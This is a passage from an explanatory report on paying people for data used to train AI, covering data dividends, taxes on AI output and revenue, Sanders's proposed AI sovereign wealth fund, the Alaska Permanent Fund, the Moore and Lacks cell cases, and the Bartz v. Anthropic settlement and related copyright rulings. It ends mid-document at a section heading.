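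In 2018 Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued that people should think of data as labour. Technology companies had treated searches, clicks and posts as "exhaust", a by-product they could collect for free. If producing data is work, the people who do it can ask for pay. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed data unions to bargain for them. In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a data dividend in a major policy speech but left the design open.

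A wage pays people for each new task, while a dividend can also reward data they gave years ago. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists six decisions involved in designing a dividend: where the money comes from, who runs the scheme, which AI products count, whether it covers past contributions, whether people get cheques or public services, and how to value each person's data.

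They then simulated the last decision on ten small tasks, such as predicting from personal records whether someone has a high income, or from a Yelp review whether the writer was pleased. For each record they estimated how much worse the model would do without it, using influence functions, the shortcut described in the last section. Some records make a model worse, so their values are negative. Since a dividend can't send people a bill, they tried four rules for turning values into money:

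- Shift. Add the same amount to every value, so that the most harmful record ends up at zero.
- Clip. Pay nothing for harmful records.
- Absolute value. Pay for the size of the effect, helpful or harmful, because a record that confuses a model can show its developers a mistake.
- Bins. Pay everyone at or above the median twice as much as everyone below it.

Suppose five people share $100, and their records are worth 4, 1, 0, −1 and −16 to the model. The last column comes from the real simulations and shows the smaller of two groups' median payments, such as men's and women's, as a fraction of the larger, averaged over the comparisons.

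| Rule | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −16 | Smaller group's median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | $29 | $25 | $24 | $22 | $0 | 1.0 |
| Clip | $80 | $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0.24 |
| Absolute value | $18 | $4.50 | $0 | $4.50 | $73 | 0.56 |
| Bins | $25 | $25 | $25 | $12.50 | $12.50 | 0.7 |

Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and 100 when one person gets everything. Incomes in the United States scored 39.1. Clipping and absolute values produced dividends that scored as high as about 80, and a few people received 25 to 50 times the average. In the income task, the absolute-value rule paid the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman.

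The shift rule gave nearly equal payments, probably because one very harmful record lifts everyone else by almost the same amount, as in the first row of the table. It still produced unequal payments for Yelp and Amazon reviews, because a few people write most of them. Adding up each reviewer's helpful and harmful effects before applying the rule brought the index down to 1.6 or less.

The estimates were also unreliable for the most complex model. Their correlation with the actual effect of removing a record was 0.93 for the simplest models and 0.24 for a neural network that classified pictures. The datasets were small, the largest with about 420,000 records, and today's models are far more complex. A scheme meant to spread the gains from AI could therefore concentrate them, based on numbers that are mostly noise. Equal payments avoid this and don't require access to the model.

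### A fee on every generated word

In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data* (2023), the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier suggested that large companies pay $0.001 for each word their models generate, with similar fees for pictures. The US Commerce Department would collect the money and divide it equally. Raghavan and Schneier opposed paying people by the word for what they write, because that would encourage people to produce "endless drivel" or have an AI write it.

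*The AI Dividend* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023) proposes a fee on AI-generated text for American organisations with more than $10 million in yearly revenue and foreign organisations of any size, so that none can avoid it by moving abroad. The fee is due when the model produces the text, even if the user pays nothing. A product is exempt only if every creator of its training data explicitly agreed to AI use. The op-ed describes the money as going to every resident, but the policy text limits it to adults.

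The fee, a tenth of a cent per word, was expected to bring in "a couple hundred dollars" a year for each person. Paying $200 to each of about 340 million U.S. residents would take $68 billion a year, which means charging for 68 trillion words, or about 550 words a day per resident.

Companies publish at most the total amount of text their models process, not the number of words the models write for Americans, so any estimate for 2026 has to rest on assumptions. If 150 million Americans each get 1,000 words a day from a chatbot, the fee raises $55 billion a year, or $161 per resident. If one in twenty of those users also runs a coding agent, a program that works through a task on its own, and it writes 100,000 words on each of 250 working days, the fee raises another $188 billion and the dividend rises to about $710.

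No company could pay that total, which is more than 18 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Fees for the chatbot user alone would come to $30 a month, more than a $20 subscription brings in. Developers sell text by the token, roughly three-quarters of a word, so the fee comes to $750 per million tokens, or 30 times the price of output that sells for $25 per million. Raghavan and Schneier thought most uses would remain affordable even with a fee 100 times the cost of generating the text. That may be true of a short email, but not of an agent that writes a novel's length of code and notes every day. Companies would shorten the output or hide it, and the fund would collect much less than $710.

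A fixed fee per word therefore takes up a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper, and the policy text provides only for raising it. A fee set as a percentage of revenue adjusts automatically. At 5 percent, the $20-a-month subscriber would bring in $1 a month, however many words the chatbot writes.

### Taxing what a company cannot account for

Under the word fee, a developer that licensed 99 percent of its data owes as much as one that licensed none. Nicholas Vincent, who led the simulations, has proposed a tax that falls as the licensed share rises. Vincent (2026) presumes that part of any highly capable AI system's earnings came from common data, such as Wikipedia, public code and users' clicks. The company can reduce this presumed share by showing where its data came from.

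In his example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rents, which are profits above an ordinary return. The law presumes that half of this, $5 billion, came from common data. If the operator proves that half of the data that mattered was licensed or otherwise fairly obtained, the taxable amount drops to $2.5 billion. At an assumed tax rate of 20 percent, the company would owe $500 million instead of $1 billion, and each American's share would be about $1.50.

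The evidence would come in stages:

1. The company lists its datasets.
2. It records how it obtained each one.
3. It supplies proof, such as a licence.
4. It reports how much training used each dataset.
5. It trains test models on different mixtures of data, to show which datasets produced the abilities.

Independent auditors would check the file, and the tax authority would set the rules. Companies would have to explain more for more capable systems.

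The last stage is the hardest, because overlap between datasets makes the results easy to exploit. Suppose a developer trains on Wikipedia and also licenses a commercial encyclopedia with much the same facts. The developer will credit the encyclopedia, and an auditor will find it hard to prove otherwise. Vincent foresees other tricks, such as training on another model's outputs or buying licences from an affiliate, and wants rules against both. He also warns that the scheme fails if companies capture the auditors.

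The tax also tends to reduce its own revenue. At a 20 percent rate, a company that accounts for another $1 billion of income saves $200 million, so it will spend up to that much on licences. That money goes to owners of large catalogues, and the public's dividend falls. Vincent counts it as a success whether companies pay the tax or buy licences, since either way they pay somebody. But people who contribute only forum posts and search queries would do better if companies paid the tax.

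His proposal also drops the number of users as a measure of how much a company relies on public data. Vincent and other researchers had suggested that measure in a 2021 report. They also advised against calculating individual cheques for past data and preferred spending the money on public goods.

### Half the shares

Public ownership would avoid having to measure a company's use of data. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. The bill's opening findings call AI a public resource that draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", which is the common-ownership argument for compensation.

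The U.S. Senate's text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI to pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. It would lose no cash, but each existing owner's stake would halve.

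The bill covers models trained with at least 10^25 calculations, AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, and advanced robots, so it would affect many companies besides chatbot makers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the number of companies covered first among the plan's practical problems. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations, and only those operations would owe the tax.

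Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose them from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, with no more than four from one party. They would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors to company boards to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial solvency. Those directors could pursue these goals even at the expense of profits, and nobody could sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

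Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year on direct payments, health care, education and housing, in any mix. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and the payment at more than $1,000 per person. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares. The money would have to come from the dividends that companies pay their shareholders, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

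The size of the cheque therefore depends on company boards. The table compares the plan with a much smaller one that OpenAI has discussed, assuming 340 million residents and that everything is paid out in cash.

| Public shares | Value | Paid out each year | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the covered companies, if they pay dividends of 5% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| Half of the covered companies, if they pay dividends of 0.5% | $7 trillion | $35 billion | $103 |
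| 5% of OpenAI, paying 5% | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and of Anthropic, paying 5% | about $93 billion | $4.6 billion | $14 |

The plan may also fail in court. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, warned in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, but it didn't say on what ground. The most likely ground is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair payment. Opponents could also call the levy a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill's drafters called it an excise tax, which is usually exempt from that rule, but the label doesn't settle the matter because the government would end up with half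 the company and seats on its board.

### Voluntary shares

President Trump has favoured companies giving shares by agreement. In June 2026 he told reporters he would soon meet AI companies about it, and that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Roll Call. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and that Anthropic was staying out.

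The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* describes a plan for every leading American developer to put 5 percent of its shares into one fund, modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. OpenAI had been talking to the Trump administration for more than a year, but the talks were at a "conceptual" stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts the value of OpenAI's part at $42.6 billion, based on the company's $852 billion valuation in March.

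OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake. Anthropic has written about national funds with stakes in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher tax on capital gains, could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Musk has called for a "universal high income" paid by federal cheque. Company promises are worth little until someone specifies a percentage, because the companies may one day have to pay. OpenAI has named 5 percent, though the table shows how little that would pay at today's value.

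The federal government is also not well prepared to be a shareholder. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) found federal holdings scattered across at least four agencies with no common list. Only one of the four had clear legal authority to own shares. The largest well-known holding is a stake in the chipmaker Intel that cost the government $8.9 billion, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026).

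By early December 2026 none of this had become law. The Congressional Research Service found no public details of Trump's talks as of July, and no agreement appears to have followed. Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends in January. He would have to reintroduce it with a Senate majority behind him, as Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Sanders may also put other AI measures ahead of the fund. In a Senate speech on 1 December, he called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

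### What Alaska's dividend has done

Nearly everyone who proposes a dividend cites Alaska. The state set up its Permanent Fund with oil revenue 50 years ago and has paid residents a yearly dividend for about four decades. The fund now holds more than $89 billion.

The payment comes every year, but the amount varies. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, so a household that budgeted around the 2022 payment received 60 percent less a year later. A 5 percent payout from $89 billion would be about $4.5 billion, and paying $1,000 to each of roughly 740,000 Alaskans takes about a sixth of that. The state spends much of the rest on public services, and the legislature decides each year how much goes to cheques. Sanders's bill would leave Congress to make the same decision.

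The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska, which pays residents an annual dividend, with a weighted mix of other states. They found no fall in overall employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Critics of cash payments often expect people to stop working, and the study is good evidence on that question for payments of $1,000 or $2,000 a year, but it can't settle what would happen if payments were large enough to live on.

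Alaska's fund also differs from the AI plans in what it owns. The state turned oil money into shares in many industries, so the dividend can continue even if the price of oil collapses. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies and could not sell them. If their value fell by 60 percent and they cut dividends in proportion, the $1,029 payment would drop to $412, possibly in the same year that people who worked in AI lost their jobs. A fund that sold a tenth of its shares each year and bought a broad mix of investments would be much more like Alaska's, but it would give up some of the votes that Sanders wants the public to have.

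One political advantage of paying everyone is that voters notice cuts, as they do across Alaska when the state's dividend shrinks. A contributor with a contract needs a lawyer when payments stop. Public attention has probably helped to preserve Alaska's dividend, though it hasn't protected the amount.

### Would it slow investment?

A tax on shares that companies have already issued would do little to change what they build if everyone were sure it would happen only once. But under Sanders's bill, each time a covered company issued shares to investors or staff, it would owe the fund an equal number.

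Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, and the fund and private shareholders each own half. The company raises $10 billion by selling new shares, so it is now worth $110 billion. The fund still owns half, or $55 billion, and the new investors hold shares worth the $10 billion they paid. That leaves $45 billion for the old private shareholders, $5 billion less than before. They avoid a loss only if the project that the money pays for is worth at least $20 billion, twice what it costs. Borrowing or using the company's own profits doesn't cause this loss, but young AI companies have little profit and rely on selling shares.

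The threshold makes this worse. A firm with $199 million in AI receipts owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes half its shares. If investors think a start-up has a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and nearly all its value lies in the cases where it does, they will pay about half as much for its shares. A bracket system like the one in the windfall formula would remove the jump, for example by taking a larger percentage of the shares as receipts rise.

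Supporters answer that the present arrangement also has drawbacks. The scholars whose framework Sanders followed argue, in the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, that a tax on shares both raises money and gives the public a voice inside the largest AI companies. An ordinary tax on profit can also raise money, but it would collect very little from a company that reinvests everything. A 5 percent stake without the rule on new shares would raise money from such a company and harm investment far less than Sanders's bill would, but it would raise a tenth as much as the bill.

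### Who controls the companies, and who bears the losses

Sanders wants the votes as much as the money, so that the public can "stand up and say no" to developments that threaten jobs or safety. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block most decisions but make few on its own.

Owning shares in AI companies can also make the government a weaker regulator. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit a model's release. Even a small stake could matter, since 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the state would have a reason never to let AI companies fail. American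 Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that putting government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives, and expects consumers to pay for them.

Shares without votes would avoid part of this. The public would get the money, and other laws, such as a licensing requirement for dangerous models, would control the companies. But a treasury that counts on $350 billion a year has a reason to favour lenient regulation, whether or not it votes, so the regulator should be a separate body with its own budget.

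According to the summary of Sanders's bill, if the companies lose value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. This is true in the narrow sense that the government would pay nothing for the shares, so it couldn't lose money it had invested, as it could with Intel. The public would still lose income it had come to expect. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts but does not stop Congress from spending other money on one. Congress would be under more pressure to do so because a yearly cheque to every household would be at risk.

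### Contributors abroad

Models learn from text and pictures made all over the world, but these American plans all pay Americans. Raghavan and Schneier reply that American data is the most valuable for models used in America, and that other countries can charge their own fees. Such fees work well for Germany or Japan, which have many paying users, but do little for Kenya, whose workers labelled text for OpenAI and whose people spend far less on AI. A country can only tax AI use within its borders, and its citizens may have contributed much more than they buy.

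Sanders's bill has a wider gap between the people whose contributions justify the payments and the people who receive them. Its justification is that AI is built on the knowledge of all humanity, but it would pay every "man, woman and child in the United States". Divided among 8.2 billion people, $350 billion comes to about $43 each, which is a small sum for most Americans but useful to somebody living on $2 a day.

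Vincent finds a single global fund the most attractive in principle, because the common data crosses borders. He thinks national or regional funds are more realistic, with a treaty that sends part of each fund's income to shared projects. If the American fund contributed a tenth of its income, each resident would get $926 instead of $1,029, and $35 billion a year would go abroad. Few voters would choose that unless other rich countries did the same, so it needs a treaty.

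### Is a payment to everyone still compensation?

Under the equal dividend that Raghavan and Schneier defend, a novelist with twelve books and someone who has never posted anything online would each get $1,029. They argue that nobody can tell whose data mattered most, and that a model needs ordinary writing as well as good writing. Their argument is strong for the average web page but weak for large, distinctive collections, whose effect developers can estimate.

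The equal payment is also far too small to compensate people whom AI has harmed. An illustrator who loses $30,000 a year in commissions would get back about 3 percent of it. The dividend fits the common-ownership argument, but it does not address the complaints about consent. Raghavan and Schneier's plan would give companies a licence to train on public data in return for the fee, so a writer could not refuse.

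A dividend also would not encourage anyone to make new data, because people would be paid whether or not they contribute. For these reasons, it works best alongside individual contracts and claims. A legislature that adopts a dividend has to decide whether it replaces any of those contracts or claims. If the law leaves this open, a developer sued by a novelist could argue that it has already paid her through the fund.

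## Paying for contributions already used without a deal

A novelist whose book a developer copied without asking has no contract, so she can't enforce a payment formula or renegotiate a price. She can sue, join a settlement, press for a law that makes developers pay, or hope that the developer pays voluntarily. Patients whose cells became commercial products faced the same choices decades earlier, and their success depended heavily on the legal theory they chose.

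### Two patients whose cells made money

In 1976, doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. For the next seven years his doctor, David Golde, had him travel back from Seattle to give blood and other samples. Golde and a colleague used Moore's cells to grow a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, and the university patented it in 1984. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 of its shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

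Moore sued for conversion, a claim that someone has used the owner's property without permission. If he owned the cells, he could ask for a share of the money made from them. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court rejected that claim. The judges reasoned that the patented cell line was the product of the researchers' work and differed from the cells in Moore's body. They also feared that ownership would expose every laboratory that later received the cells to a lawsuit, even if it didn't know that consent was missing.

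The court did let Moore sue Golde for hiding his financial interest when he asked for Moore's consent. That claim concerns what a doctor must tell a patient, so it gave Moore no share of the cell line's income. Moore later settled, reportedly for a modest sum. A web author has no doctor-patient relationship with an AI developer, but does have copyright, an ownership right that Moore lacked.

In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without asking her. She died that year. The cells became HeLa, the first human cell line that could reproduce indefinitely, and laboratories all over the world still use it. In 2021, her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a company that sells HeLa cells, for unjust enrichment. To show that it wasn't decades too late, the estate argued that Thermo Fisher knew how the doctors had obtained the cells, and that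 each new sale was a new wrong. Thermo Fisher replied that the deadline for suing had passed long ago.

The two sides settled in August 2023 on confidential terms, before the judge had decided who was right. Within days the estate sued Ultragenyx, which uses HeLa cells to make gene therapies, and in 2024 it sued Novartis and Viatris. That same year, a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss the Ultragenyx case. The ruling makes further settlements more likely, though it does not establish that the company owes anything.

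The family has also received things that no court ordered. Since 2013 relatives have sat on a panel that reviews requests to use the HeLa genome data held by the US National Institutes of Health. In 2020 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a research charity, gave a six-figure sum to a foundation named after Lacks. The charity chose the amount, and nobody could have sued for more.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

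In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic over its library of books. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies from two pirate sites, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It had also bought printed books and scanned them. American law lets people use a copyrighted work without permission if the use is fair. Courts judge fairness by weighing the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

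Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, reproduces the judge's summary, which treats three kinds of copying separately:

- Training Claude on the books was fair use, because the purpose was "exceedingly transformative".
- Scanning the printed books that Anthropic had bought was fair use too, since each scan replaced a paper copy.
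- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use.

Anthropic kept the pirated files even after deciding never to train on them again, according to a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). The judge could therefore treat the library as a separate wrong. Rights-holders welcomed that part of the ruling but disliked the rest. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* objects that he gave too little attention to the effect on the market for books.

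Only the piracy claim remained for trial. American copyright law lets courts award statutory damages, a sum per work, without proof of loss. The usual minimum is $750, and the maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000. For the 482,460 works the settlement eventually covered, a jury could have awarded anything from $362 million to $72 billion. The authors risked losing on appeal. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each listed work before costs.

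Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal on 20 July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) limits eligibility to books among the pirated copies that had an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent. The book also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

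Those conditions left about 7 percent of the seven million copies on the list, although duplicates account for part of the reduction. Several Italian publishers asked the judge to widen the list, but she refused because people outside a class have no standing to object to its settlement. Outsiders can still sue on their own, and some already have. The Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) gives the company behind the Chicken Soup for the Soul books and the journalist John Carreyrou as examples.

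Anthropic is paying the Bartz settlement in four parts, and had paid $1.05 billion plus interest by August 2026. According to Bartz class counsel's *Status Report* (2026), $991 million of that remains after lawyers' fees and other costs, or $2,203.56 for each of the 449,731 claimed works. The last $450 million is due by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event if that comes sooner. After lawyers' fees, it should add about $933 per work, in line with the estimate in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026), bringing the total to about $3,136 plus interest.

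The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the week of 23 November for the first payments, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that authors began to receive them that week. Owners who disagree about how to split the payment for a work have to wait for a later round.

### What the $3,000 pays for

The agreement supports a narrower reading of the settlement than the one common in news reports, which describe it as payment for training Claude. Anthropic told the court that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. On that account, the authors are receiving $3,136 for books whose pirated copies were not used to train any released model. An author whose book Anthropic bought, scanned and used for training is paid nothing for it, because the judge ruled that this was fair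 use.

The amount also came from the number of works, the range of statutory damages and each side's guess about how a trial would end. It doesn't depend on anything that would affect a book's contribution to a model, so a 900-page history of medicine and a forgotten thriller earn the same. The sum would have been no different if Claude had failed commercially, and it doesn't rise if Anthropic's income grows tenfold.

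The price of a text can also differ for reasons unrelated to its value to a model. A used copy of a novel might cost $10, and under Alsup's ruling a developer may scan it and train on it. Under the settlement, Anthropic pays about $3,100 for a pirated copy of the same novel. HarperCollins licensed titles for $5,000 each. The text and its value to a model are the same in all three cases, but the settlement price reflects how the developer obtained the file, and the licence fee probably includes something for avoiding a lawsuit.

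In return, authors released only claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of their books up to 25 August 2025. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stresses that claims about Claude's outputs and about future conduct survive. It compares the settlement with a proposed one over Google's scanning of books, which a judge rejected in 2011 partly because it would have released future claims. An author can therefore take the $3,136 and still argue later that a model's answers compete with the book.

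### Other rulings and settlements

Courts elsewhere have looked at different parts of the process, as the table shows. The status of the American cases comes from a summary by the Utah law professor Contreras (2026), dated 30 July.

| Case | What the developer did | Result | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, Delaware, February 2025 | Trained a rival legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of cases | Not fair use | An appeal court heard arguments on 11 June 2026 |
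| Bartz v. Anthropic, California, June 2025 | Trained on books and kept a pirated library | Training fair, library not | Settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta, California, June 2025 | Trained the Llama models on books | Fair use, because the authors brought too little evidence | Trial planned on other issues |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI, England, November 2025 | Trained an image generator abroad | The model does not contain copies, so selling it in Britain did not infringe copyright | Getty lost most of its case |
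| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | Trained on song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat | The model contains copies, and OpenAI owes damages | Open to appeal when the court ruled |

The judge in Kadrey, Vince Chhabria, thought that training without permission would usually be unlawful because a model could flood the market with competing books. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. If courts adopt Chhabria's view, an author's claim will depend on lost sales. That would favour romance writers, whose readers may accept a machine-made substitute, over authors of specialised reference works that models draw on but can't replace.

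The Munich claim depended on memorisation, so it can cover lyrics that a model repeats but not the millions of texts from which it learned only general patterns. The Ross case concerned a direct competitor whose tool did not generate text. None of these theories entitles a contributor to payment just for improving a model's abilities, so a crystallographer whose data taught a model something valuable would lose under all of them.

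Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) reports that American judges are moving towards the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, though the law firm expected no final answer that year. McKool Smith, another law firm, identifies the next major decision as the ruling on fair use requested in the cases against OpenAI. Other claimants have made deals without waiting for a ruling. PYMNTS reports that Warner Music ended its lawsuits against the music generators Suno and Udio and planned to launch joint platforms with them, so its compensation for past use became part of a licence for future use.

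A developer can also pay without a lawsuit. Adobe trained its picture generator, Firefly, on images from its own marketplace, Adobe Stock. Adobe believed its contributors' terms allowed this, but no one had set a price for it. In September 2023 the company paid each contributor a bonus based on how many pictures they had placed there and how many licences those pictures had recently sold. Sales to human customers are a poor measure of a picture's value for training, and contributors had no say in the formula. Still, they were paid within months of the product's launch, while Vacano, the cameraman of Das Boot, waited 14 years.

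### Making developers pay by law

Legislatures can require payment where the parties agreed on none. Under a statutory licence, developers may use protected works without permission but must pay a fee set by law or by a public body. A levy works more like a tax. Many European countries already add a small charge to the price of devices that can copy music and films, and share the money among rights-holders, because nobody could collect a fee for each private copy.

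| Proposal | Payer | Base | Rate | Who receives the money | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's blanket licence | Developers that earn money from models trained on protected works | Worldwide revenue from those models | A government-appointed committee decides | Creators, through one national body | Committee proposal, December 2025 |
| European Parliament | AI providers | Not settled | Not settled, but no single flat fee for everything | Rights-holders | Non-binding resolution, March 2026 |
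| Arthur Mensch's levy | Every company selling AI models in Europe | Revenue | Not settled | A European fund for new work and the cultural sector | Suggestion in a newspaper article, March 2026 |
| Learnright | Anyone who trains on a protected work | Whatever the parties agree, with a revenue share likely | The market decides | The copyright holder | Academic proposal |

Under the Indian plan, which came from a committee of the commerce ministry, creators could not withhold their works and developers would not have to negotiate. Developers would pay only once a product earned money, and those that had already trained their models would owe royalties too. Nasscom, which represents India's technology companies, dissented and wanted an exception that would let developers train for free.

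A 2019 EU directive allows companies to analyse works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, and developers argue that this covers AI training. The European Parliament asked the European Commission to look at payment for past use, but Parliament can't propose a law itself, so any new law depends on the Commission. Parliament rejected letting developers train on everything for one flat fee, so its members are unlikely to accept a blanket licence like India's.

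Mensch runs Mistral, a French AI company that would have to pay the levy. In return he wants legal protection for developers that train on material openly available online. The levy would also apply to American and Chinese companies, and Mensch says the present rules put European developers at a disadvantage. The levy is a reasonable way to support culture, but it is not a way to pay what is owed for past use, because the money would fund new work. An author whose novel was used to train Mistral's models in 2024 might get nothing unless she applied for a grant.

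A learnright differs from all three because an owner could refuse permission to train on a work. Pasquale and colleagues, who propose it, set aside the levies and compulsory licences that others have suggested and would add the new right to those copyright holders already have. They expect reasonable prices because AI can learn from many sources, so no single owner could demand an excessive price. Having so many sources could also push prices for ordinary works close to zero. A learnright does little about models that have already finished training, though developers train new ones often and an owner could bargain before the next run.

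### The sums for one author

Consider a novelist with one registered book on the Bartz list. Her payment depends mostly on her contract:

| Author | Author's part | Total from both payments |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published novelist | 100% | $3,136 |
| Novelist with a publisher, under the default split | 50% | $1,568 |
| Textbook author whose publisher claims 85% | 15% | $470 |
| Textbook author whose publisher claims 95% | 5% | $157 |
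| Author who never registered the book | none | $0 |

Suppose a law requires every developer to pay 1 percent of its revenue. As in the specimen fund, books receive 30 percent of the money. All seven million books share that 30 percent equally, whether or not they are registered, and the novelist splits her share with her publisher.

| Yearly revenue of the developers that pay | Royalties at 1% | For each book | Novelist's half | Years to match $1,568 |
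|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13.07 billion, OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $131 million | $5.60 | $2.80 | 560 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $43 | $21 | 73 |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $429 | $214 | about 7 |

The settlement is far better for her unless AI revenue becomes enormous or the royalty rate is much higher than 1 percent. At 5 percent, with $100 billion of revenue, her royalties would match the settlement in about 15 years. She would also need to win only once to receive the $1,568 from Anthropic. She could in principle collect from other developers that pirated her book too, whereas the royalty covers the whole industry.

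Most of the difference comes from how many people share the money. If Anthropic's $1.5 billion had gone to seven million books, each would have received $214 before costs. The registration requirement kept payments large by excluding most books. The royalty reaches authors who never registered, and unlike the settlement, it rises with AI's success. A 30-year-old novelist who expects AI to earn trillions might reasonably prefer the royalty.

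### Who loses when authors have to claim

Small creators do worse than average under the settlement. Novelists can choose an equal split with their publishers, but educational books do not have that option, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the court in October 2026 that publishers were claiming 85 to 95 percent in many cases, sometimes for out-of-print books whose rights may have returned to the author. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports the association's estimate that educational authors make up roughly a quarter of the class.

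An author who disagrees has to discuss it with the publisher and can then go to a neutral court-appointed official. Some authors have lost their contracts, which don't mention AI training anyway. A lawyer charging $300 an hour would use up the $1,098 gap between a 15 percent share and an equal split in less than four hours. Bloomsbury, by contrast, reported a first receipt of £7.2 million (about $9.3 million) in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). At half of each first payment, that would cover some 8,400 titles, enough to make a legal team worth paying for.

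Authors' groups have asked publishers to give up their claims on out-of-print books and to spend part of their receipts on writers who missed out because nobody had registered their copyright. Publishers have no legal duty to do either.

Language was also a barrier for one class member, a Spanish speaker in Mexico who had suffered a stroke and said she had received no translation of the notice. The judge let her withdraw after the deadline but did not excuse a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer who also missed it, because the administrator had sent him several notices.

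Most creators outside the Bartz list don't know whether a developer used their work. The TRAIN Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in January 2026, would let copyright holders obtain a subpoena for a developer's training records by certifying a good-faith belief that the developer had used their work. Chen (2026) expects the bill to strengthen creators in licensing talks, but points out that developers will claim trade secrets and that President Trump might veto it.

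A statutory royalty appeals to people with small claims mainly because it requires no lawsuit or evidence from each author. But if it costs $2 to check an author's identity and send the money, an annual payment of $2.80 is hardly worth making. The scheme could hold payments until they reach $50, which would take 18 years at that rate, or give the money to a writers' pension or grant fund.

### Charging for the past

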